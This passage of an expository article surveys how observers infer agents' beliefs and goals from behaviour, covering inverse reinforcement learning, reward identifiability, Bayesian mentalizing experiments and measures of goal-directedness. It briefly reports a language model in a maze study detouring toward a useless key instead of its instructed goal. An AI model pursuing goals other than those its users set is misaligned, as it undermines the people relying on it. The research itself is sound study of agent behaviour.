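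The original task does not require the device to make such bets. Nayebi makes the same point more generally, that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states its tasks never test. The memory an agent must have therefore depends on the tasks in the collection. Similarly, Wentworth's repaired regulator had to store a full posterior only because its later tasks were varied.

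### Knowing the causes as well as the transitions

The general-agents theorem followed a related result from 2024, in which Richens and Everitt showed that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one fixed environment.

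Suppose each state records whether it is raining and whether the ground is wet. The transition probabilities show how often the two occur together after each action, and they are enough for an agent to plan with. They generally do not show whether the rain causes the wet ground or the wet ground causes the rain. The difference matters if someone changes the environment by putting a roof over the ground.

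The transition probabilities carry some causal information when an agent's choice of action counts as an intervention. Nayebi shows that an observer can then recover how likely each result is if the agent takes a given action. The observer generally can't recover what would have happened in the same case if the agent had acted differently. For instance, if two medicines each cure half of all patients, the probabilities are the same whether they cure the same people or different ones. An agent could prescribe optimally for every new patient without any belief about whether the other medicine would have cured the previous patient.

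### Whose model an observer recovers

The theorem gives the true environment's probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds there. Richens and colleagues contrast this with Savage's approach, which fits beliefs and utilities to a person's choices whether or not those beliefs are accurate. They also describe a variant in which the agent only has to do well according to its own model. The same calculation then recovers that model, including its mistakes. If a robot wrongly thinks the door opens 70% of the time, its choices between waving and nodding will reveal that estimate.

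This variant requires less than Savage's theorem, because the agent's choices may be imperfect and the observer needs to know only the agent's first actions, not a complete ranking of options. But it assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be evidence that agents need one.

It also relies on the agent pursuing the goals as the observer understands them. Suppose a second robot correctly thinks that the door opens 30% of the time but has confused the words "open" and "stuck". When the observer asks for more than k openings, this robot aims for more than k failures. It will make exactly the same choices as the first robot, just as a two-door device that distrusts the signals and avoids the food behaves like one that trusts them and wants it. The many goals narrow the possible beliefs to a single number only because the observer has fixed what each goal means. Inferring a belief from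 known goals is thus the counterpart of inferring an agent's goal from a known environment.

### Information without a separate model

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. In machine learning, a *model-free* agent is one whose designers train its behaviour directly, without building or training a component that predicts the environment. The theorem shows that if such an agent becomes competent enough, its policy contains the information in a predictive model. It does not show that the agent uses this information to plan, or that any part of the agent works as a model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and make no further claim about what the agent knows.

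A printed list of instructions, one for each of the robot's tasks, could satisfy the theorem. The entry for the sticky door would be "nod if k is 2 or less, otherwise wave". An observer could work out the door's probability from this entry, but nobody would say that the list predicts what the door will do. For a wide range of goals, such a list would soon become impossibly long. Cifuentes points out that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so an agent that handled them all would need a far more compact method. Using a component that predicts the environment could be that method, but the theorem does not rule out others.

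The term "world model" is currently used for both cases. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies it broadly to learned representations of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, and notes that people sometimes regard even a policy as containing one implicitly. The difference matters for attributing beliefs when something changes. If the door is oiled and now opens 80% of the time, an agent with a separate estimate of the door's probability can change that one number and choose correctly for every goal that involves the door. An agent that relies on the list has to replace every affected entry. Until the door is oiled, the two agents have the same policy, so an observer can't tell them apart by their choices.

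## Inferring beliefs and goals together from observed behaviour

The observer of the sticky door could give the robot any goal and see which option it chose. Someone studying an animal, a shopper or a tennis player usually has only a record of choices and has to infer the reasons from it.

An attributed model and a goal together determine what an agent should do, apart from ties. Inferring the model and the goal from behaviour is hard because each contains more unknowns than a policy does. In an environment with ten states and three actions, a policy consists of 20 free numbers, two probabilities for each state (the third follows because they sum to 1). A reward function has 30, one for each action in each state, and the transition probabilities have 270, nine for each action in each state. So an observer who knows the transition probabilities can't work out the whole reward from the policy,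 and one who knows the reward has far too little information to work out the transition probabilities.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the separate work on this problem by economists, who call it dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists, who call it inverse reinforcement learning.

### Choices that vary

Real agents do not choose the same action every time. Both fields therefore replace the optimal policy with a noisy one, in which better actions are more likely:

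π(a | z) = exp(Q(z, a)/σ) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(z, a′)/σ).

Here z is the state, which the agent can see, and σ measures how erratic the agent is. Q(z, a) is the value of taking action a now and continuing in the same noisy way. It satisfies a version of the Bellman equation:

Q(z, a) = R(z, a) + γ Σ_z′ T(z′ | z, a) V(z′), where V(z) = σ log Σ_a exp(Q(z, a)/σ).

V is a smoothed maximum of the Q values, and it approaches the ordinary maximum as σ shrinks to zero.

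The noise lets the observer infer how strongly the agent prefers one action to another, whereas a perfectly consistent agent would reveal only which action it prefers. If the agent chooses one of two actions 88% of the time, their values differ by 2σ. The observer can infer only the ratio of this difference to σ, because an agent that wants everything twice as much and is also twice as noisy behaves identically. The examples below therefore set σ to 1.

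The two fields explain the noise differently. Economists assume that the agent has private reasons that change from one occasion to the next, and that it always chooses the best action given those reasons. Machine-learning researchers assume that the agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the private reasons follow a particular bell-like distribution, both accounts lead to exactly the equations above. In that case, we can't tell from any record of states and actions which account is right, even though they attribute different goals to the agent.

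### When the observer knows the environment

Suppose a forager's nest has two tunnels. The right one leads to a patch with berries, the left one leads to a bare patch, and the trip ends at either patch. The forager takes the right tunnel 88% of the time. An observer might say that it values the berries at 2 and does not care which tunnel it uses, or that it values using the right tunnel at 2 and does not care about berries. Both descriptions give the right tunnel a value of 2 and the left a value of 0, so they fit the behaviour equally well.

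This is an instance of a general ambiguity. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

R_h(z, a) = R(z, a) + γ Σ_z′ T(z′ | z, a) h(z′) − h(z).

The added part is called a *shaping term*. It adds reward when the agent moves to a state where h is high and subtracts the same amount, apart from discounting, when the agent leaves. To show that this does not change behaviour, we can substitute the values Q(z, a) − h(z) and V(z) − h(z) into the Bellman equation with the new reward. The terms in h(z′) cancel, and the equation holds. The values of all actions in a given state z differ from their old values by the same amount, h(z), so the action probabilities stay the same.

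Conversely, any reward that fits the policy must have the form R_h. The policy fixes the differences between the Q values in each state, so any other reward that fits must lower all the Q values in a state by the same amount h(z). Substituting those values into the Bellman equation gives R_h. An observer who knows T, γ and σ can therefore recover the reward up to a shaping term.

This ambiguity doesn't matter for some purposes. If someone adds a reward of known size, such as seeds worth 1 in the bare patch, both observers predict that the forager will choose the right tunnel 73% of the time, because the environment still works as before. The ambiguity matters when the transition probabilities change. If someone swaps the tunnels so that the left one leads to the berries, and the forager knows it, the first observer predicts that it will go left 88% of the time, and the second predicts that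 it will go right 88% of the time.

Watching the forager after the swap therefore helps. Before the swap, the extra reward for using the right-hand tunnel and the extra reward for reaching the berries had to add up to 2. If the forager now goes left 88% of the time, the tunnel reward minus the berry reward must be −2. The forager must then value the berries at 2 and be indifferent between the tunnels. Rawat and Rust cite a general theorem by Cao and colleagues from 2021, which says that an agent's policies in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determine its reward up to a constant, because one reward has to fit both policies. A shaping term that leaves behaviour unchanged in the first environment usually changes it in the second. If the environments differ enough, only adding the same constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged in both.

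The theorem assumes that the agent knows how each environment works. The forager shows what happens if the observer gets this wrong:

| Behaviour after the swap | If the observer assumes the forager knows | If the observer assumes it hasn't noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left 88% of the time | It wants berries | No fixed reward fits both periods |
| Still goes right 88% of the time | It likes the right tunnel and is indifferent to berries | It may want berries, like the right tunnel, or both |

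If the forager wants berries but hasn't noticed the swap, an observer who assumes it knows about the swap will attribute choices caused by its false belief to a preference for right-hand tunnels. More data won't correct this error, because the forager's choices fit that preference perfectly.

With only one environment, an observer can still infer a unique reward by adding assumptions. For example, assuming that the reward depends only on where the agent is excludes a preference for tunnels. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk from demonstrations and then lost the use of two legs. A method that had learned only to match the demonstrated behaviour failed completely, while one that separated a reward from the shaping term let the robot develop a new, crawling gait. That separation is guaranteed only when the reward depends on the state alone and the environment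 is deterministic.

Another assumption fixes the reward of one action in every state. Researchers studying readers of serial fiction assumed that quitting the story has a reward of zero. Shaping leaves that reward unchanged only if h(z) equals γ times its expected value after quitting, at every state. When γ is below 1, only h = 0 satisfies this, so the assumption rules out shaping. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit the observed choices perfectly and still predict the wrong behaviour when conditions change.

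An observer could also accept that several rewards fit the behaviour. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) keep the whole set of candidates and choose the policy whose greatest possible loss is smallest. If an engineer has to choose a tunnel for the forager after the swap, and the two descriptions above are the only candidates, choosing either tunnel could mean a loss of 2. Tossing a coin gives an average loss of 1 under both descriptions. Lazzati and Metelli use this smallest worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the evidence is for the task at hand. By that measure, the original record is useless for choosing between the swapped tunnels but adequate for choosing between the original ones.

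### When the observer knows the goal

An observer who knows the agent's goal can instead infer what the agent believes its actions will lead to. Suppose the forager values berries at 4 and each patch has berries on only some days. If it goes right 88% of the time when it uses a tunnel, it must think berries are 50 percentage points more likely on the right. It might believe the chances are 90% on the right and 40% on the left, or 60% and 10%.

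An observer can tell these two pairs of beliefs apart by giving the forager a third option with a known value. If a seed worth 1 always lies in the nest, a forager with the first pair of beliefs takes the seed about 6% of the time, and one with the second pair about 18%.

Rawat and Rust report that Anderson and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to estimate what professional tennis players believe about their serves. In their model, the state is the score and the action is the direction of the serve. They assumed the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They restricted the form of the server's beliefs about how each direction affects the chance of winning, which greatly reduced the number of unknowns.

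Both assumptions are plausible for tennis, but the estimated beliefs depend on them. If a player avoided a good serve to save it for a later game, a researcher using the method would conclude that the player underrated that serve. Few activities have a goal as clear as winning a game of tennis, which is probably why researchers more often fix the beliefs and infer the goal. Economists most often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the actual probabilities of events.

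### When both are unknown

If the observer knows neither the model nor the goal, behaviour in one unchanging environment rules out no model at all. The proof uses a reward that Rawat and Rust describe as a trivial estimate:

R̂(z, a) = log π(a | z).

This sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. For the forager, the reward is −0.13 for the right tunnel, −2.13 for the left, and zero for either patch. If V is zero in every state, Q equals this reward. The action probabilities sum to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the Bellman equation holds. The transition probabilities multiply only zeros, so the same reward fits whatever the agent believes about the consequences of its actions.

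This explains nothing, because it amounts to saying that the agent dislikes whatever it seldom does. It also fails in new conditions, since it predicts that after the swap the forager will keep going to the right, even if the forager knows about the swap and wants berries.

For any model T′ and any numbers V(z), the less trivial reward log π(a | z) + V(z) − γ Σ_z′ T′(z′ | z, a) V(z′) also fits the observed policy. So each model has its own large family of goals that fit. This adds to the ambiguity from the trade-off between probabilities and payoffs about the same states.

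Bayesian inference gives a way to combine evidence about both unknowns. Let M be a candidate model, including a starting belief, and let bₜ be the belief that M implies at time t after the agent's actions and sensor values so far. The noisy rule gives the probability of each action for each pair of M and R, so

P(M, R | record) ∝ P(M, R) · Πₜ π_{M,R}(aₜ | bₜ).

The first factor is the observer's prior, which is how plausible the observer found each pair of model and goal before seeing any actions. The product measures how well the pair predicts the actions. If the observer cannot see what the agent sensed, the formula has to average over what the agent might have sensed.

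When two pairs of beliefs and goals predict the same behaviour, the formula leaves their relative probability where the prior set it. Suppose the forager keeps taking the right-hand tunnel after the swap. It may want berries and not have noticed the swap, or it may know about the swap and like the right-hand tunnel. Both pairs predict every choice equally well, so if the observer initially considers the first nine times as likely as the second, the ratio will still be nine to one after a thousand trips. A prior that favours simpler pairs does not reliably favour the correct one.

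### People watching someone look for lunch

People attribute beliefs and desires together all the time, usually from very little evidence. *Rational Quantitative Attribution of Beliefs, Desires and Percepts in Human Mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether they do so roughly as the Bayesian formula prescribes. Participants watched animations of a student walking across a campus to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks could park in two spots on the campus, and a building could hide one spot from the student. Participants rated how much the student wanted each kind of food and what the student had believed about the hidden spot.

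In one typical scene, the student can see the Korean truck from the start but walks past it and looks behind the building, where the Lebanese truck is parked. The student then goes back to the Korean truck. Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, although no Mexican truck ever appears.

A simplified calculation shows how this conclusion arises. Suppose the student's favourite is equally likely to be any of the three, and the student expects either the Lebanese or the Mexican truck at the hidden spot, also with equal probability. Say that the student walks on with probability 0.9 if the favourite is the truck expected there, and 0.1 otherwise. On seeing the Lebanese truck, the student turns back with probability 0.9 if Korean food is the favourite, 0.1 if Lebanese is, and 0.5 if Mexican is. Multiplying these numbers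 gives:

| Favourite food | Expected the Lebanese truck | Expected the Mexican truck | Posterior probability of this favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Lebanese | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Mexican | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

In the same table, the probability that the student expected the Mexican truck is 0.71. The belief and the desire support each other because the walk makes sense only if the student had both.

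Baker and colleagues compared their full model with simpler ones. One assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were. Under that assumption, only the first column of figures in the simplified calculation applies, and Mexican becomes the *least* likely favourite, at 0.22. Another model left out the effort of walking, and a third used only features of the movement, without any beliefs or desires. The full model's predictions closely matched the participants' average ratings, and the comparisons showed that its separate parts improved the fit.

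Beliefs and desires could be distinguished in this experiment because both the model and the participants had information about what the student could see. The look behind the building divided the walk into a part before the student knew which truck was there and a part after. The researchers also allowed only a few possible beliefs and assumed that tastes stay fixed and that the student prefers to walk less. Without that last assumption, the student might have taken the longer walk because they enjoyed it. The student is an animation with no real beliefs or desires, so the experiment measures how closely the model agrees with human judgement, not how accurately either infers mental states.

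### Inferring what a forager assumes

*Inverse rational control* fits an agent's assumed model of the environment together with its rewards and penalties. The observer describes both with a few parameters, computes the best policy for each setting of those parameters, and searches for the setting that makes the observed actions most probable. The agent may perform badly in the true environment, since the method requires it to be rational only under its own assumptions.

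In *Rational Thoughts in Neural Codes* (2020), Wu, Kwon, Pitkow and colleagues applied this method to a foraging task in which food becomes available at boxes at random times. The agent gets noisy cues about the food and incurs a penalty for moving between boxes or pressing a button to get food. The agents were simulated, so the researchers knew the agents' assumptions and penalties and could confirm that the method recovered them. This tests the method when its own assumptions hold. With a real animal, researchers have no correct answers to compare with, so they can check only whether the fitted description predicts further choices or brain activity.

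Suppose a simpler version of the task has one box, food is worth 1, and each press of the button empties the box and carries a penalty. An animal presses every eight seconds. If it believes that an empty box refills with probability 0.1 each second, eight seconds is the best interval when the penalty is between about 0.19 and 0.23. If it believes the probability is 0.2, the same interval is best when the penalty is between about 0.50 and 0.56. We therefore cannot tell from the intervals alone whether the animal expects slow refilling or has a high penalty for pressing.

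A cue can distinguish the two descriptions. When it presses, the first animal thinks there is a 57% chance that the box is full, and the second thinks there is an 83% chance. So if a light indicates a 70% chance of food, the first should press at once and the second should wait. But this works only if the animal interprets the light as the observer assumes. If the observer also had to estimate how much the animal trusts the light, the animal might be waiting because pressing takes a lot of effort or because it doubts the light. The method therefore needs varied cues, and a description of the animal with few enough unknowns that the observer can determine them from its responses to those cues.

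### A language model's map of a maze

Researchers can look for an artificial agent's beliefs inside the agent instead of inferring them from its choices. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model saw the whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It attempted each of 300 grids ten times. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

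The researchers then trained a small neural network, known as a *probe*, to predict what was in each square from the model's *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute. They used activations from just before the model began to reason about its move. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11×11 grids, it identified 76%, while a simpler probe limited to weighted sums of the activations identified only 39%. In the decoded maps, the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares from their true positions, even on the largest grids, but walls were often missing.

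If a decoded map represents what the model believes, then a move can be a mistake on the true grid and still be the best move on the map. Arghal and colleagues counted how often this happened:

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100% | 94.6% | – |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
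| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average across grid sizes, 57.9% of wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

There are reasons for caution. Some matches must be luck, since in an open area with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four moves are optimal. The decoded map also fits the moves least well in the mazes, where the model makes the most mistakes. Overall, the moves fit the true grid better than the decoded one, by about 87% to 82.5%, which is odd if the model acts on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this happens because a blurred map is reduced to a single position for the agent and another for the goal. When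 they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps fitted better than the true grid did. Part of that improvement is automatic, though, because allowing more positions makes more moves count as optimal.

The probe shows that the activations contain a rough map, but it is also unclear whether the model uses this map to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues tried to change the moves by replacing activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions the probe reads, had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer.

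The comparison separates belief from goal by assuming that the model wants to reach the goal square, as instructed. Another experiment in the same paper gives a reason to doubt that this is all it wants. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. An observer might say that the model wants keys, or that it wrongly believes it will need one. The researchers suspect that it learned to associate keys with progress in games, which could support either description. If an observer does not assume the goal, a wrong move on an ordinary grid could reflect a different goal rather than a wrong map.

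The setting was also easier to interpret than most because the whole grid was visible. The researchers tried hiding parts of it, but the model kept returning to known dead ends, as did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable model. The experiment therefore tests how accurately the model represented what it had just read, not how it would update beliefs about things it could not see.

### Pedestrians with known beliefs

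Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a neural network to infer beliefs and desires, showing it the right answers during training. They simulated pedestrians in a town with 24 destinations in six categories, such as places to eat. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a list of the destinations it believes are open. All 24 are open, but most pedestrians wrongly believe three to five are closed. A pedestrian picks a category, then picks a destination in that category that it believes is open, and walks there by a nearly shortest route.

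The network's input was ten earlier trips by the same pedestrian, five recent ones, and the start of the current trip. Its task was to estimate the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, then predict the destination from those estimates and the current path. The researchers trained it on 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians and tested it on 480 further trips by the same pedestrians and 480 by new ones.

Halfway through a trip, the network predicted the right destination 36% of the time for both groups. A Bayesian calculation based on the pedestrian's past destinations and on how pedestrians choose routes scored 35% for the familiar group and 40% for the new group. With the complete path, the network scored 56% for the familiar group, compared with 93% for the Bayesian calculation.

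The network inferred desires much better than beliefs. It correctly inferred 76% of beliefs about whether a destination was open or closed, but most of those beliefs were "open", so guessing "open" would usually be right. A better measure is the *F1 score* for "closed", which combines the share of the network's "closed" answers that were right with the share of "closed" beliefs it identified. The network scored 33%. If a pedestrian believes four of the 24 destinations are closed, calling all 24 closed would score 29%. Removing the belief part of the network changed its accuracy in predicting destinations by less than one percentage point.

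Doering and colleagues also edited the estimates to see how the prediction changed. Replacing a pedestrian's estimated preferences with those for another category raised that category's predicted probability by 13 to 34 percentage points, depending on the test. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. The 1.5-point effect became statistically borderline once the researchers allowed for repeated trips by the same pedestrian.

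The network could learn to tell beliefs from desires because the simulation supplied the correct answer for each and preferences never changed. If a pedestrian in the simulated town stops visiting a café, the only explanation, apart from chance, is that they believe it is closed. A real person might instead have grown tired of it. Without fixed preferences or labelled examples, the same trips would fit either explanation. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that they can check the inferred beliefs and desires because they know the true ones, not because behaviour alone would identify them. For real people, they suggest indirect evidence, such as whether someone changes route only after a public announcement that a service has closed. This would help because an announcement changes what people believe about the service but is unlikely to change how much they like it.

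## Choosing among attributions that all fit

Indirect evidence can rule out some explanations of what an agent does, but several usually remain. The two-door device's policy fits at least three. The device may trust the signals and want the food, or it may distrust them and want to avoid the food. Under the trivial attribution, it believes that a single departure from its own rule would end its chances of success. Most people would choose the first, and researchers have proposed several criteria that might justify the choice. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the justification depends on the limits of what real agents can do, but they have only begun to study it.

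### Predictive gain

Dennett's test is whether attributing beliefs and goals to a system helps an observer predict what it does. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, describes this as a trade-off between a description's brevity and the errors it causes. In one thought experiment, a demon guards a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. An observer who knows nothing of the demon can predict the gas's behavior quite well by saying that it wants to shrink into the left chamber. If the demon doesn't work on weekends, this description fails on those days, and a longer one that includes the exception may be better.

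Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the test into a calculation. They compare two classes of description. A "device" maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" pursues a goal. If both classes are equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [P(record | agent) + P(record | device)].

An experiment with this method uses a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four balloons. A device's move depends on the kind of square in front of it and its last move, which allows more than 10¹⁴ rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. Each class's score is an average over all its members, so one member that happens to fit raises the score little if most of the others do not.

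The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each class assigns to the moves. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
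| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The agent description makes the straight path about 940 times as probable as the device description does. It also fits the inefficient path better, because few simple reactions would have led to that balloon.

The result depends on which descriptions the observer includes. For the path with two balloons, the agent class scores 30.3 if agents may change their goal. If the goal must stay fixed, the score is 92.1 and the device is the better description. For the random moves, the method gives a 92% probability of a device, but choosing each of the four moves with probability 1/4, a description outside both classes, fits better. It scores 138.6 for 100 steps, which makes the record about 20 times as probable as the device class does.

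Including every possible program and giving shorter ones more weight doesn't remove the need for such choices. A program for a device can contain instructions for finding the best action for a goal. Any agent can therefore be described as a device by adding only the length of those instructions, so no amount of evidence can favour the agent description by more than a fixed factor. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. This gives the agent description an unfair advantage, because the method doesn't penalise it for the time its planning takes. They propose to compensate by giving goals a lower prior, but the observer must again choose how much lower.

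*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that the experiments used only small grids. They also assumed that every agent knew the grid, so they compared only goals, not beliefs. The method can include agents with uncertain beliefs, but it could not determine whether a device wants the food or avoids it. Both hypotheses predict the same actions, so observing those actions would not change their relative probability from the prior.

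### Simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that when two descriptions predict equally well, the usual advice to choose the simpler one fails if the agent may be irrational. They split an agent into a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy π. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π.

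Suppose someone sets an alarm for six every evening and switches it off every morning to go back to sleep. We would normally say that this person wants to get up early and lacks the willpower. At least three degenerate pairs fit as well:

- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else. The person is then perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do.
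- The planner produces this policy whatever the reward is, and the reward is always 0. The person wants nothing.
- The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does. The person is perfectly irrational.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Given any pair that fits, a program can apply p to R to obtain the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into one of the degenerate pairs. Therefore

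K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c,

where c is the length of those extra instructions. No sensible explanation can be simpler than the degenerate ones by more than c.

Another pair reverses the sensible reward and uses a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. On this reading, the person wants to stay in bed but plans as if they wanted to get up. The reversal adds only two minus signs to the program, so preferring simpler programs hardly helps to distinguish a person's goal from its exact opposite. A machine that tries to help the person could do harm if it confused the two. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if any reward is possible, every policy the machine could follow risks at least half the greatest possible loss.

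They prove that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be, but only conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex. Their evidence is that a sensible pair has to separate bias from preference in great detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already contains the size of each effect, but the observer must add a judgement of which part counts as bias, and such judgements vary between cultures and even with the order of questions.

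One can question how much the inequality shows, because even a small c can matter. If each extra bit in a program halves its prior probability, a pair that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less probable. Which pair benefits depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the sensible pair would be the simplest of all in a suitably contrived language, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

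A second reply is that an observer could look for the planner and the reward inside the shortest program for the policy. If a planner and a reward actually produce the behaviour, that program may contain both, and the degenerate pair would then be short only because its program calculates the sensible pair first. This works only if the agent has such parts, and a human brain may not contain anything that corresponds to a single reward.

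The argument also requires a pair to reproduce the policy exactly. Orseau and colleagues mention the network that proposes moves without searching ahead in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short but predicts its moves imperfectly. If the short description gives each actual move a probability of one half, specifying the moves takes one additional bit per move. An exact description doesn't need those bits, but if it is a million bits longer, it gives a shorter total only after a million moves. An observer with a limited record can therefore prefer the sensible description on grounds of simplicity and fit together. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the entire policy, so any exact description eventually gives a shorter total than an inexact one.

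Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational and which rewards are likely. People often agree about each other's wants and failings, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions, which people could not have learned from observation alone.

### Measured goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility U than by guessing at random. For each level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the system. In a fully observed environment, these are the noisy policies used in inverse reinforcement learning. A single number β sets how strongly the policy π_β favours actions with high utility, and the score is

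MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ | zₜ) − log(1/|A|) ) ].

MEG stands for *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, and |A| is the number of actions. The expectation is over what the system actually does.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, each half the time, and moves one way. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β predicts that rate, and the average logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. So does a mouse that always goes away from the cheese, because β may be negative, though MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

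A doorstop has only one action, so it scores zero, as does any system whose actions cannot affect the utility. Scores are also lower for goals that are easy to achieve. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region at the edge of a small grid while avoiding a cliff. Enlarging the region from one square to three lowered the optimal policy's score from 37.8 to 16.8. Many policies would have reached the larger region, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to.

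The measure does not exclude the trivial attribution by itself, because every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if U can depend on the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer choose which variables U may depend on and leave out the actions. This choice can change the score. A mouse that always goes right, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 if U depends on getting the cheese and 0.69 if U depends on where the mouse ends up. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score may show only that the observer has measured the wrong variable.

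The measure also accounts poorly for false beliefs, because it calculates utility from how the environment really works. If a mouse wants cheese but has learned to interpret its smell backwards, it always walks away from the cheese, and the measure treats it exactly like a mouse that avoids cheese. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if they differ in the first step and so spend their time in different places.

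### Response to changed consequences

A thermostat keeps a room warm, but it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if the heater started blowing cold air. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) focuses on this kind of case and defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. The paper also gives a procedure for finding agents from data about causes and effects.

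By this definition, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have designed it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The discussion page *discovering agents* on the forum LessWrong quotes this example from the paper, along with a similar one about machine learning. Most systems trained by reward would behave differently only if someone retrained them in the changed environment, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent.

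MacDermott and colleagues object that the procedure depends on how someone draws the causal model. The model must label some variables as *mechanisms*, which determine how other variables behave, but the definition does not specify which ones. Whether the same mouse counts as an agent depends on whether the model has these labels. The answer is also either yes or no, whereas Dennett's view allows for degrees. Still, they see an advantage in the approach, because an observer who changes how the environment works may be able to distinguish a true goal from one that merely coincided with it.

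Suppose someone rewires the two-door device so that each door gives access to what is behind the other, and the device's makers know this. If they trust the signals and want the device to get the food, they will have it open the right door when most signals are "left". Makers who distrust the signals and want it to avoid the food will do the same. This response counts against the trivial attribution because it shows that what lies behind the doors matters, but it doesn't show which of the two goals the device has. To determine that, the observer needs a case in which the belief is not in doubt, such as an open door with the food in plain view.

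### What the system is for

An observer can also choose between interpretations by looking at where a system came from. Virgo and colleagues say that if it makes sense to ask which interpretation is correct, the question is about something outside the system, such as its designer's intention. If an engineer built the two-door device to find food and tested its signals, the first description is correct. For an organism, natural selection can take the engineer's place. Suppose the flower that has only a clock is pollinated by insects that fly by day. Its ancestors reproduced because they were open by day, so its purpose is to be open by day, and if it is flown to the other side of the world, it is mistaken about the time.

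Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan have developed theories of this kind, known as *teleosemantics*. Their main attraction is that they allow for failure. A broken thermostat is still for keeping a room warm, although its behaviour is far from optimal for that goal. A method that looks only for goals the behaviour serves well would have to attribute a different goal to it.

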